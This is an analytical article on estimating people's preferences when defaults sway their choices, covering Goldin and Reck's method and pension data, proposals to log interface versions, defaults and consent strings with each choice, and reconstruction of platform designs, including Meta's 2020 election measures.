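Averaging 40% and 60% gives an adjusted population estimate of 50% instead of 53%. The unadjusted figure was too high because established customers made up two-thirds of the consistent choosers but only half of all customers. The adjustment assumes that new customers who follow the default have the same preferences, on average, as new customers who don't. This assumption would be wrong if those who follow the default care less about their data.

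When the observed traits aren't enough, an analyst may be able to use a "decision quality instrument", Goldin and Reck's term for something that makes people less sensitive to the default without affecting which option they prefer. Their examples include the time people have to decide and whether they must first memorise a ten-digit number. On a website, it could be the number of steps needed to change a setting, if the company varied that number at random.

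Goldin and Reck illustrate this by adding a second set of hypothetical figures to the privacy example. In this version, the original rates come from customers who had to go through several menus to change the setting, and the new rates come from customers who could change it with one tap.

| Changing the setting | Consent under opt-in | Consent under opt-out | Consistent choosers | Of those, prefer sharing |
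|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several menus | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| One tap | 45% | 50% | 95% | 47% |

The easier design turns another 20% of customers into consistent choosers. The share who always say yes rises by five points, so a quarter of this additional group prefer sharing (0.05/0.20 = 25%). This suggests that people who follow the default are less likely to prefer sharing than the consistent choosers. The easier design narrows the estimated share of all customers who prefer sharing to 45–50%.

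Some evidence suggests that ease of opting out affects consistency. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (2026) studied automatic enrolment of low-income employees in Germany's public pension system, which raised participation by 23 percentage points although most people opted out. The default effect was weaker when the options were simple and opting out was easy. But a company that simplified a privacy setting might also rewrite the explanation beside it. If the new text changed what people wanted, the simpler design would not be a valid instrument. The estimate is also unreliable if the instrument affects few people, because small errors in the consent rates then change the result substantially.

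Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) start with people who chose a pension contribution without a default. They then use a model of how strongly defaults attract people to predict what others would choose under each default. The analyst therefore doesn't have to infer preferences from people who rejected a default, but does have to assume that choices made without one are a good guide to what people want.

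### Pension enrolment at one American firm

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm stopped asking new employees to sign up for its pension plan and began enrolling them automatically, with a contribution of 3% of salary unless they chose otherwise. The share of new employees who enrolled rose from 49.1% before the change to 85.9% after it. Staff hired in the years before and after the change had similar incomes, ages and other observed traits, which supports the assumption of exogeneity.

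The formula implies that 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers and that 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimates for the whole workforce depend on further assumptions.

| Assumptions | All employees who prefer enrolment | Those who follow the default and prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Separability, exogeneity and consistency | At least 35.0% | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| The same, with monotonicity | 49.1–85.9% | Anything from 0 to 100% |
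| All four, and consistent choosers are at least as keen as others | 49.1–77.7% | At most 77.7% |
| All four, and consistency is unrelated to preference among people with the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% | 70.9% |
| All four, and within such groups people follow the default only when little is at stake for them | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The third row has some support in the data, since groups with more consistent choosers also had a higher share who preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the share who preferred to enrol was also about 41 points higher in the better-paid group. The estimates suggest that most employees under 30 on the lowest pay preferred not to enrol.

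Young, low-paid employees may have undervalued their future, in which case even their consistent refusals were partly mistakes. But employees could keep the employer's matching contributions only after two years, so those who expected to leave before then had a good reason to refuse. Goldin and Reck found that groups with a stronger estimated preference for enrolment also had more people still at the firm two years later, and the correlation explained over 90% of the variation between groups. This is evidence that the method picked up real differences in what employees wanted, although the groups could also have differed in how much they valued the future.

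Averaging the two enrolment rates gives 67.5%, well below the 77.7% among consistent choosers. People who follow the default enrol in one group and don't in the other, so they pull the average towards one half. An analyst who pooled data from an A/B test of two defaults and ignored which one each user saw would make the same error.

### If the question creates the preference

Goldin and Reck assume that each person has a preference that exists independently of the default. Many psychologists think that people instead construct preferences when they have to make a choice, so a different question can produce a different preference. Bernheim accepted much of this view in a later article. He suggests that someone can be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite without any overall sense of how well they are doing. If they have to choose, they weigh these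 feelings then, and the weights may depend on the context. In his view, "true preferences" may be useful for describing behaviour, but they don't literally exist in people's heads.

If this is right, some of the 25% who follow the default in the privacy example have no preference about data sharing for an analyst to discover. The problem is probably worst for new and abstract questions, such as whether a company may train AI models on someone's chats. With autoplay, by contrast, people who have watched it start hundreds of episodes have much more to base a preference on.

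Bernheim replies that partial conclusions about what benefits people don't require true preferences. If someone will pay $3 for an object under one frame and $5 under another, the analyst can conclude that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them, and leave the exact value undecided. The privacy example can be read the same way. In it, 40% of customers would share under either default, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would go along with the default. These percentages describe what people would do. They depend on exogeneity and monotonicity, but not on whether the 25% have a hidden preference.

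Goldin and Reck likewise point out that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers lack a preference worth counting can use the consistent choosers alone. The 53% figure then needs no adjustment for the people who follow the default.

These replies work only if the group of consistent choosers is reasonably stable, and it can shrink as researchers test more frames. In the 2002 experiment with buttons, around 70% of people were consistent across the two defaults, but only 55% were consistent across both defaults and wordings. With enough frames, there might be hardly any consistent choosers left. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices could become almost useless as a guide if the analyst included every conceivable situation, which is one reason they let the analyst exclude some.

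Bernheim would exclude choices based on a misunderstanding of what the options lead to. Suppose a woman picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. Her choice of box is a poor guide to what is good for her, but her liking for bananas is not mistaken. By this test, an analyst could exclude the answers of people who missed the "NOT" in a consent question. The test is less useful when two clear and accurate descriptions emphasise different consequences and people respond differently to each.

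Consistent choices can also change with experience. In the search engine experiment, a third of the Google users who were paid to switch to Bing kept it afterwards. Many of them would presumably have chosen Google under either default at the start, so they would have counted as consistent choosers who preferred Google. That would have been a reasonable description of their preference at the time, but it wouldn't have predicted their preference after using Bing.

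More broadly, Salant and Rubinstein consider it a strong assumption to treat choices as evidence of well-being, even when the choices are consistent. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues that frames themselves matter for welfare. If that is right, the options people end up with are not enough to show which default is better for them. The formula would still estimate what the consistent choosers chose, but a company couldn't use it alone to justify a default.

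### The data the method needs

For each user who faced the setting, the analyst needs to know which option they ended up with, what the default was at the time, and how they came to face that default. The records must include everyone who did nothing, because the formula uses shares of all users, not just those who changed the setting. The analyst doesn't need to observe any user under both defaults, or to know whether a user who kept the default had looked at the setting.

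If every user had the same default, the data give only a minimum for the share who prefer the other option. A company that had only ever used opt-in could say that at least 40% of its customers preferred sharing, but the other 60% might include any number who would have agreed if asked. If it had only ever used opt-out, it could say that at least 35% preferred not to share.

If the company used both defaults but didn't record which customer had which, it would be like Salant and Rubinstein's observer who can't see the frame. With equal groups, consent rates of 40% under one default and 65% under the other would appear in the log as 52.5%, and an analyst couldn't tell the customers who always share from those who follow the default. Recording the default fixes this only if the analyst also knows whether it was assigned at random or by joining date, country, plan or earlier choices. Otherwise,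 the gap between the two rates could come from the default or from differences between the two groups.

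## Recording the interface version and active defaults with each choice

When a service displays a screen, it has the information about the default that Goldin and Reck's method requires, and could store it then with the rest of the choice context. There appears to be no adopted standard for doing this with preference data, and no published proposal seems to cover all the fields described here. But companies and researchers already record nearly all of these fields somewhere, mostly to prove consent or track experiments. The proposal below combines these practices.

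### What to record

| Field | What it contains | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Interface version | An identifier for the exact design on screen | Mistaking a redesign for a change in taste |
| Experimental variant | The test the user was part of, and their group | Averaging over people who saw different designs |
| Options shown | Each option, in order of appearance | Treating an option the user never saw as one they rejected |
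| Default | What would happen if the user did nothing | Giving a choice that followed the default as much weight as one that went against it |
| User acted | Whether an action by the user produced the outcome | Counting inaction as an active choice |
| Settings | The relevant values, who last changed each one and when | Attributing the company's decision to the user |
| Terms version | The rules in force at the time | Treating an answer to an old policy as an answer to a new one |
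| Eligibility | The options open to this user's plan, age group or country | Counting people who couldn't choose an option among those who declined it |
| Probability of this design | The chance that the service would show this design to this user | Mistaking a difference between groups of users for an effect of the design |

The interface version already includes any experimental variant, but a separate field for the variant makes it easy to find everyone in the same test. The default is worth storing even when the user acted, because the user may have either gone against the default or accepted it. For example, one user might tick an empty box to share their data, while another presses "Accept" below a box that was already ticked.

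The "user acted" field needs more than a yes or no, because a service often can't tell whether anyone was there. A viewer who watches a countdown and one who is asleep both do nothing, though the time since the last button press would help to separate them. The service also has to write a row when people look at the home screen and leave, or an analyst won't be able to calculate what share of viewers chose a video.

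The probability is the least familiar field. Suppose a service shows a new page to 80% of new visitors and 20% of returning ones, and that 30% of new visitors and 60% of returning visitors who see the page accept its offer. With 1,000 visitors of each kind, 800 new and 200 returning visitors see the page, and 360 of these 1,000 people accept. That is 36%, but the rate would be 45% if everyone saw the page. An analyst who knows the probabilities can correct for this by counting each acceptance 1/p times, where p is the chance that this visitor would see the page:

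(240/0.8 + 120/0.2) / 2,000 = 900/2,000 = 45%

The correction is impossible if p is zero for some group, because the log has no examples of how that group responds. Knowing that p was 1 for everyone is also useful, because the analyst must then look outside that period for a comparison.

### The completed row

In the opening example, user u4471 played video v8820 for 312 seconds at 20:41:07, and four different evenings could have produced the same row. With the nine fields added, the rows would differ. These values are also invented:

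| Field | Search | Home screen | Autoplay | Free plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface version | search-52 | home-81 | player-37 | home-81 |
| Experimental variant | None | None | Countdown test, five seconds | None |
| Options shown | v8820, v1034, v5517 | Twelve videos, v8820 fourth | v8820, "Stop" | v8820, then eleven locked videos |
| Default | Results stay on screen | Home screen stays | v8820 plays | Home screen stays |
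| User acted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autoplay setting | On, unchanged since sign-up | On, unchanged since sign-up | On, unchanged since sign-up | On, unchanged since sign-up |
| Terms version | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Eligibility | Whole catalogue | Whole catalogue | Whole catalogue | v8820 only |
| Probability of this design | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An analyst could now tell the four evenings apart. The 0.5 probability in the autoplay row also means that half of comparable viewers had no countdown, so the analyst could compare how long the two groups watched.

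The autoplay setting is the same in all four rows, although it affected only one of them. A service needs to store with each choice only the settings that could have changed the outcome.

### Consent strings

Many websites in Europe already record some of this context with a visitor's answer to a cookie banner. They do so through the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a voluntary standard from IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising. The standard lets websites pass the answer to advertising and measurement companies, known as vendors, which usually have no direct contact with the visitor. The consent tool that displays the banner encodes the answer in a line of text called a TC string.

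*GDPR::IAB::TCFv2* (Peczenyj, 2023), the documentation for a program that decodes these consent strings, lists their main fields. They include the dates the consent tool created and last updated the string, the tool's identity and version, the screen on which the visitor consented, the language, and the vendor list version. Its sample string decodes to tool 21, version 7, screen 2, English, and vendor list 23. Tool makers should increase the version number with every change, so that it records which version the visitor used.

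The string also contains the version of the framework's policies. In Azerion's *iab-tcf-v2*, another decoding program, policy version 3 stands for TCF 2.1, 4 for TCF 2.2 and 5 for TCF 2.3. The version can affect how an analyst interprets an answer. IAB Europe's *FAQ* (2023) explains that TCF 2.2 replaced the legal descriptions of each purpose with plainer ones, added examples and required the banner's first screen to give the number of vendors. Websites didn't have to ask everyone again, so a log from early 2024 could contain agreements from people who had read either description.

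The string has no field for the default or the layout. The framework doesn't require a button for refusing everything on the first screen, although Nouwens and colleagues found that this button affects how many people consent. An analyst would have to use the tool's identity, version and screen number to look up whether the button was there. But each tool maker numbers its own screens, and websites can often customise their banners, so these details may not identify exactly what a visitor saw.

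Until recently, a string could also leave out which vendors the banner had listed. European law sometimes lets a company with a "legitimate interest" use personal data without consent, but people can object. Under TCF 2.2, a 0 in a vendor's legitimate-interest field could mean either that the visitor had objected or that the banner had never mentioned that vendor. The zeros in Kuaishou's RecFlow data are ambiguous in the same way.

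IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025) explains that the new version requires a list of the vendors shown. Consent strings created from March 1, 2026 are invalid without it. Consent tools could add the list to older strings only if they had kept their own record of these vendors. Otherwise, they had to wait until each visitor renewed or changed their choice, and nobody could recover the missing context.

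Websites have a commercial reason to comply. Google warned that an ad request might receive only "Limited ads" if it carried a new consent string in the old format. A video service that fails to log its options faces no comparable penalty. Google also has a supplementary string for advertising companies outside IAB Europe's list. It lists the companies the user accepted and then the others that the banner disclosed, so the two lists together record the options shown.

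At least one format also records whether the user acted. consentmanager's *Compressed Custom IDs Format* has a one-bit field that is 1 if the user clicked accept, reject or save, and 0 if the banner appeared but the user has not chosen yet. The Dutch donor register similarly distinguishes "yes" from "no objection".

### Proof of consent

Under EU data protection law, a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that people gave it. Regulators' guidance suggests that a website could keep information about the session, documentation of the consent process at the time and a copy of what the person was shown. Saying that it configured the website correctly isn't enough. Keeping these records is close to what this section proposes, although a company that needs to prove consent has less reason to keep equally good records of people who refused or did nothing.

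The TCF no longer requires participants to keep records of consent. IAB Europe explains that national regulators had recommended different methods, so it left participants to decide how to comply. Regulators also disagree about how often a website should ask people to renew their choices, recommending intervals from 6 to 24 months. An analyst comparing consent between countries would therefore need the date of each answer.

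There are also more general formats for consent records. The Kantara Initiative's Consent Receipt Specification (2018) has a field for how an organisation obtained consent, and ISO/IEC TS 27560 (2023) covers the structure of a consent record, including the privacy notice. Both deal with permission to use personal data, so they have no fields for things like a video's position in a feed.

### Experiment logs and recommendation datasets

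Researchers who run experiments have to record which variant each participant used, because they can't compare the groups without it. Maxwell and Hauff, in *Developing Contemporary Web-Based Interaction Logging Infrastructure* (2021), describe LogUI, an open-source tool that records what people do on a web page. Every entry in its log includes identifiers for the application, the session and the "flight", their term for a variant of the application. In one study of a search engine, each of five interfaces was a separate flight. The 120 participants averaged 799 recorded interactions in ten minutes, which made about 96,000 log entries. A researcher could tell which interface each entry came from.

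LogUI lets researchers add other context, such as a participant's group or the rank of a clicked search result. Maxwell and Hauff recommend recording only what a study needs, because too much data can be overwhelming. This is good advice for researchers who know their question in advance, but it is harder to follow for a commercial log, which people may use years later for questions nobody had thought of, as Koren did with the Netflix ratings. In 2021, Maxwell, Hauff and other developers were only beginning to consider a common log format.

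Public recommendation datasets contain some of the other fields. Besides the reason each track started, Spotify's streaming sessions record whether shuffle was on and whether the listener had a premium account, which partly covers settings and eligibility. Yambda, a 2025 dataset from the streaming service Yandex Music, marks whether each event followed a recommendation or the listener found the track independently. KuaiRand, a 2022 dataset from Kuaishou, marks videos that the app inserted into feeds at random, so analysts can see how people respond to videos that weren't chosen to match their predicted tastes.

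Open Bandit, which Yuta Saito and colleagues released in 2020, records the position of each item shown on the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN and the probability that the site's recommender would show it. Of these examples, that probability is the closest to the last field in the proposal, but it applies to items rather than designs. An analyst can use it to estimate how many clicks a different selection of clothes would have received, but not the effect of moving the site's buttons. None of these four datasets identifies the interface version or who last changed a setting.

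### Storing a reference instead of a copy

A service can store the details of the choice context in a table, with one row for each configuration's layout, wording, defaults and rules. Each logged event then needs only a short identifier for the configuration in use. At a billion events a day, 8-byte identifiers take 8 GB a day, whereas a 2 KB copy of the context in every event would take 2 TB. A table of a million 2 KB configurations takes only 2 GB.

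TC strings work in a similar way. Each contains the number of a vendor list, and IAB Europe archives the lists. According to *Encode/decode consent information with the IAB GPP Framework*, the documentation for a program that handles several such formats, the Canadian version of the string stores the tool, tool version, screen, vendor list and policy version in a total of 48 bits. IAB Europe began a second series of lists with TCF 2.2, so a program reading a string needs the policy version to know which series a list number refers to, and it would be simpler never to use the same number for two configurations.

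Rows in the table should stay unchanged once events refer to them. A table that listed ChatGPT's reasoning levels only by name would have hidden OpenAI's change to the Standard level in January 2026. One safeguard is to calculate each identifier from the configuration itself using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. Any edit to the file then almost certainly produces a new identifier. With 8-byte identifiers, the chance that any two of a million configurations would share one is about one in 37 million.

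Some context, such as a list of videos, differs for nearly every user and can't go in a shared table. A list of twelve videos takes 96 bytes if each has an 8-byte identifier. The configuration identifier adds 8 bytes, whether the user acted adds one, and the probability adds four. The total is 109 bytes per event, or 109 GB for a billion events, which is still only about a twentieth of 2 TB. Most people rarely change their settings, so these can go in a separate history with one row per change.

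The service could save more space by storing the list of options once per screen and recording the list's identifier in every event on that screen. Kim and Lee objected to separate storage because an analyst might match a play to the wrong list. That risk mostly disappears if the service creates the identifier when it displays the list and copies it into each event, because the analyst then doesn't have to match records by time.

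Engineers' time probably costs more than storage. Maxwell and Hauff report that some researchers who adopted LogUI struggled to find where in their own code to start and stop it. A company with hundreds of screens would have this problem many times. If the file that controls a screen also supplies its identifier, engineers don't have to describe each design twice, but they would still have to add identifiers by hand for any part of a design that isn't in such a file.

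### Rare settings and privacy

Recording detailed settings with each choice can make it easier to identify someone. Twenty on/off settings have more than a million possible combinations (2²⁰), so a person who has changed several of them may be the only user with that combination. If it appears in two datasets, anyone who has both could link that person's records. Replacing the combination with an identifier doesn't help, because an identifier unique to one user also singles them out.

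A record of consent is itself personal data, so a company needs a legal reason to keep it. Lotame's *Legitimate Interests Assessment for TC String Processing* (2024) justifies storing these records, called TC strings, as a way to show that people consented or did not object. Lotame, an advertising data company, also converts its own part of each string into a yes or no, which reveals less about the person but doesn't show which version of the banner produced it. European guidance on consent warns companies not to use their duty to prove consent as a reason to collect excessive data.

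Some of the most useful fields reveal very little about a person. Knowing that someone was in a test group with half of all users only halves the number of people they could be, and millions may share an interface or terms version. A service could store these fields with every event, record only the settings that affect the choice, and delete the detailed records sooner than the rest. Before releasing data, it could replace any combination of values shared by fewer than, say, 50 users with "other". Maxwell and Hauff also mention personal data stores, which would let people control who uses their records, but the data would omit anyone who refused access.

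Merging rare combinations also discards information useful to the analysis. Since most people leave settings alone, the users with unusual combinations are mainly those who changed a default, and under Goldin and Reck's assumptions their choices reveal the most. A company can avoid some of this loss by running the analysis internally and publishing only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust its calculations.

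### Trade secrets

A company that considers its designs and experiments trade secrets may object to publishing records of its interface versions and defaults, but it can still keep them for its own analysts. Designs already released to the public aren't very secret, because competitors can open the app and take screenshots. The list of current tests, the share of users in each and the results are more sensitive.

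A company releasing a public dataset could replace the names of designs with arbitrary codes and publish a key to a few properties of each design, such as which option was preselected. VK's public dataset lacks such a key. A company that published a key would still decide which properties to include, and it might not mention that the "decline" button was hard to notice. Outside researchers would need another record of the page to check for such omissions.

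A company might also avoid keeping such records because a court could order it to hand them over. But records can also help a company by limiting refunds to the people it misled or by proving that someone consented. Amazon's Prime refunds, for instance, would be hard to administer unless the company could tell who had seen which design. Companies with the most manipulative designs have the most to lose from documenting them, so voluntary record-keeping would probably miss some cases where records are most needed.

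### Too many versions

Large services can run many tests at once. With 30 tests of two groups each, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations of groups. If 100 million users were spread evenly across them, about nine in ten would have a combination that nobody else had. A single identifier for the whole combination would identify most users, and the shared table would need almost as many rows as there are users.

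The service can instead record each test separately, which takes 30 bits for all 30 tests. An analyst studying the countdown would use only the countdown test. If the service assigns users to each test at random and independently, the other 29 tests will affect both countdown groups about equally. But comparing these groups doesn't show whether two tests influence each other. For instance, a shorter countdown might matter only with a smaller "Stop" button. Checking all 435 pairs of tests would produce many false alarms.

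Trivial changes also create new versions, so correcting a spelling mistake would divide otherwise identical data into two groups. Analysts can rejoin the groups by looking up the properties they care about, such as the default and the wording. They still have to decide which changes are trivial, and even a few new words may matter, as Koren suspected they did for the Netflix ratings.

### Context that nobody recorded

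No list of fields will cover everything that affects a choice. A viewer may be tired, or a friend may have recommended the video that morning. But a partial record can still prevent the errors listed in the table of fields, and random assignment tends to balance the circumstances that nobody recorded. Tired viewers, for example, are as likely to be in the group with a countdown as in the group without one.

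A service could also save a full screenshot for a small random sample of events, so analysts could later check features nobody had thought to list. For a service that logs a billion events a day, saving a 200 KB screenshot for one in every 10,000 would take 20 GB a day. Maxwell and Hauff would like to add screen recording to LogUI because it could help explain why people acted as they did. The images could contain names or private messages, so the service would have to blur those details or restrict access to the images.

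Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of something that influences everyone, such as a habit of clicking "agree" on every cookie banner. A company can record how many times it has asked the same user, but it usually can't find out how many times other websites have. The company's own count is probably the first field to add to the nine.

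## Reconstructing the choice context from outside the platform

Researchers who receive a log without the interface version, the default or the options shown have to find these details elsewhere. For an old log, they depend on what other people happened to save at the time. For a new study, they can ask users to record their own screens. In the European Union they can also apply for a platform's internal data, although by May 2026 nobody had received any under the newest procedure.

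### Archived terms, pages and apps

Dated copies of terms are usually the easiest part of the choice context to get. Open Terms Archive, a public project, downloads companies' terms and policies at regular intervals and saves a new version when the text changes. The Platform Governance Archive, run by academics in Germany, collects the policies of large social media companies. An analyst can compare versions to find out when a company raised its age limit or began training AI models on users' chats. The archives supply the terms version for each row of a log, and sometimes the eligibility rules.

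A policy's wording may change on one date and affect a particular user on another. When Anthropic changed its training default, existing users had several weeks to respond, so for a time some had answered and others had not. A policy archive also omits the screen on which people accepted the policy, so an analyst with every version of Anthropic's terms would still not know that the training toggle was on by default.

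The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of public web pages, including many sign-up forms, price lists and help pages about settings. Its crawler generally doesn't log in, so it misses settings pages and personalised home screens. It also saves copies at irregular intervals. If a form saved on March 1 has an empty consent box and the next copy, from April 20, has a ticked one, the default changed sometime between those dates. The analyst can leave out the choices made in that period, or narrow down the date by looking for a jump in the consent rate in the log.

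Some websites keep installation files for old versions of phone apps. Running one may bring back an old layout, but the app may no longer connect to the service. Companies also often switch features on and off from their servers, so two people with the same version of an app can see different screens. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell from the version number which interface a person saw.

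Company announcements document some platform changes. De and Cotter (2025), in *A Taxonomy For Rapidly Changing Social Media Platforms*, analysed what Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube published about their own changes between December 2022 and January 2025. The announcements covered new features and interface updates, but De and Cotter point out that outsiders can't directly observe changes to an algorithm. They also argue that companies use announcements to make change feel normal and necessary. An analyst can use an announcement to date a new button, but the platform may also have changed in months without one.

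### Records from users and their devices

Researchers could once get some of this context from the platforms with a user's permission. In 2014, Facebook announced that it would remove outside apps' meaningful access to users' news feeds and to data about their friends (Hogan, 2018, *Social Media Giveth, Social Media Taketh Away*). Many researchers now work directly with users instead.

In data donation, participants ask a company for a copy of their personal data and give it to researchers. The law in the EU and several other places entitles people to this copy. *Digital Trace Data Collection for Social Media Effects Research* explains that these files cover past behaviour and can include private information, such as how the platform has profiled the person. Researchers can also ask participants what they were trying to do. But the files contain only what the company stored, so they won't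 show which videos were on the home screen if the company never recorded them. They are also often poorly documented, so researchers may not be able to tell whether a field called "autoplay" holds the current setting or the setting at sign-up.

Donors need some technical skill and must be willing to share their data, which makes the sample selective. Some researchers let participants choose whether to share each piece of data. Others process the file on the participant's own device and collect only totals. Both approaches protect privacy, but the first lets people remove records they find embarrassing, and the second may discard the order of events.

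A browser extension can record choices as they happen. It can read the page the website sends, so it can store the order of the options, the wording of each button and whether a box was pre-ticked. It can also record people who did nothing, and Goldin and Reck's method needs data on them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* used an extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's involvement. Researchers who assign the design themselves don't have to reconstruct it afterwards.

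Extensions mostly work in desktop browsers, so they miss phone and television apps. An extension would have recorded little in the Netflix autoplay study, where most participants watched on a smart TV. Extensions can also stop working when a website changes its code, which may be just when its design is changing.

Periodic screenshots work across apps and record the actual layout and wording on the screen. Screenomics, a system described in *Digital Trace Data Collection*, takes a screenshot every five seconds while a device is on, encrypts it and sends it to a research server, where software extracts the text and identifies objects and faces. Someone who uses a phone for four hours in a day produces 2,880 screenshots.

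Screenshots taken every five seconds can miss brief choices. A consent notice that someone dismisses after two seconds has about a 40% chance of being captured. The screenshot may also come after the person has changed a checkbox, so it won't show the default. Researchers usually have to infer a tap from the difference between two screenshots, and they can't see options further down the page. Screenshots can also contain messages from people who never agreed to take part in the study.

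All of this can be legally risky. According to the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, independent studies of platforms have either taken place in a legal grey zone, where researchers risked retaliation, or depended on close collaboration with the companies.

### Why one account is not enough

An archived page, a researcher's test account and one participant's screenshots each show only what a single visitor saw. When a service tests several designs at once, or adapts its design to each person, that visitor's screen may differ from most other people's. This is less of a problem for archived terms, because a company usually applies the same text to everyone in a country.

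Suppose a video service removes the autoplay countdown for a random 1% of its viewers. If a researcher has n accounts, the chance that at least one is in that group is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so the researcher would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of discovering the design. Only about three of those accounts would have it, which is far too few to measure its effect. Getting 500 people in the group would take about 50,000 participants.

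If the countdown disappears from a single account, the company may have removed it for everyone, put that account into a test or responded to the person's viewing history. Watching more accounts helps separate these explanations. If every account changes on the same day, the company probably changed the service for everyone. If half change, and their owners are similar to the rest in age, country and past use, a random test is more likely. But the company may have chosen those accounts using information the researcher doesn't have, such as whether a customer had declined the same offer before.

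Even a large panel doesn't show which design applied to each row of someone else's log. If 60% of the panel had a countdown, the analyst knows roughly how common it was but not which of the logged viewers had it. The analyst could still compare viewing across weeks or countries where the panel's percentages differ, as long as nothing else that affects viewing differed too.

### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

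Researchers who work with a platform can also lack a dated record of its design. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the 2020 election experiment with Facebook and Instagram feeds. They found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

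In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues disputed what this result meant. They pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, so the algorithmic feed was changing while the researchers were using it as their baseline.

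Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of links from more than a thousand news outlets. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day, November 3. They concluded that the temporary measures could account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation suggests how much the measures widened the difference between the feeds. The untrustworthy share in the algorithmic feed was 59.1% of that in the chronological feed, a difference of about 41%. If the measures had cut the algorithmic share by 24% for the whole experiment, then without them it would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78% of the chronological share, a difference of 22%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after November 3. If the measures had an effect only on those days, and people viewed the same amount each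 day, the difference without them would have been about 32%.

In both cases the algorithmic feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content. However, the calculation combines two different metrics, since Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets while the experiment classified posts by the record of whoever posted them. The 24% is also a before-and-after comparison, and people's news reading may have changed after the election for other reasons. Bagchi and colleagues mention that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

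Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. According to Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, they also said they had cautioned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The original article acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, from a later exchange about industry influence on such research, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

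The reply is sound on the narrower question, since Meta assigned people to feeds at random and the experiment still compares the chronological feed with the algorithmic feed as Facebook ran it that autumn. But the result may not hold for an ordinary month, and readers who didn't know about the measures had no reason to suspect that. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports on an editorial in *Science* warning that the measures might have affected the study's conclusions.

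Part of a dated record has since become public. A leaked draft memo from the January 6th Select Committee (2023), which investigated the attack on the US Capitol, gives dates for 12 of the 63 measures. These five directly affected the visibility of posts:

| Measure | Started in 2020 | Withdrawn | Restored in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote political videos from low-quality news pages | October 12 | Not withdrawn | – |
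| Demote probable hate speech and incitement | In stages from October 20 | December 3 | After January 6, until January 25 |
| Demote posts with keywords for voter-fraud claims | November 5 | November 30 | For other false claims, January 6–30 |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted misinformation | November 5 | December 3 | January 14–29 |
| Demote low-quality news and boost high-quality news | November 7 | In stages, December 1–10 | January 13 to February 16 |

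These dates complicate both sides' comparisons. Most of the 12 measures apparently began in October, so some were already in place during the weeks Bagchi and colleagues used as "before". A few became permanent, which makes it harder to say what Facebook's usual algorithm was. The last measure in the table also allows a sharper test, because it was off between December 10 and January 13. If it caused much of the fall in the share of untrustworthy news, that share should have risen again during that period.

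A complete record, combined with daily results from the experiment, would have allowed a better test still. Researchers could have calculated the difference between the two feeds just before and just after each measure began:

effect of the measure = (algorithmic − chronological, after) − (algorithmic − chronological, before)

A surge in misinformation that affected both feeds equally would cancel out in the calculation. The calculation works best for a measure that changed only the ranking, because demoting a post shouldn't move it in a feed sorted by time. Freezing comments in some groups could have affected both feeds, so the record would also need to include which users and feeds each measure covered. Even with that record, the calculation would not have shown how a feed without any of the measures would have affected people's political attitudes over three months, because no group in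 the experiment had such a feed.

Jackson, who helped write the memo, says that the committee received a full list with dates but never published it. The partial version is ambiguous in ways that a proper design record should avoid. It lists some measures as starting "at 25%" without explaining whether this was a share of users or the strength of the measure. One start date, January 21, is probably a mistake for October 21. Facebook also withdrew three measures early by accident, so a record of planned dates would have been wrong. The number of measures withdrawn is also unclear, since the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported as many as 22 and the memo gives at least 34.

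### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines, including data that isn't public. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights, or measures to reduce those risks. A study of whether autoplay harms children might qualify, but a study only of whether viewers like autoplay probably would not.

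CDT Europe's *Submission to European Commission Delegated Act on DSA Article 40 Data Access* (2023) suggested that researchers could use Article 40 to track the effects of changes to interfaces and algorithms. The European Commission later set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Its preamble's examples of data that researchers can request include individual users' histories of what they were shown and how they responded, data used to personalise recommendations, and data from testing new features before release, "including the results of A/B tests".

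The list therefore includes test results, but it has no separate category for the history of interface designs and defaults. It mentions changelogs, which are dated records of changes, only for content moderation. The list is not exhaustive, so researchers can still ask for design records. Another part of the preamble says that companies should supply documentation with the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. A researcher who obtained viewing histories could reasonably argue that this documentation should include the dates when the autoplay default changed.

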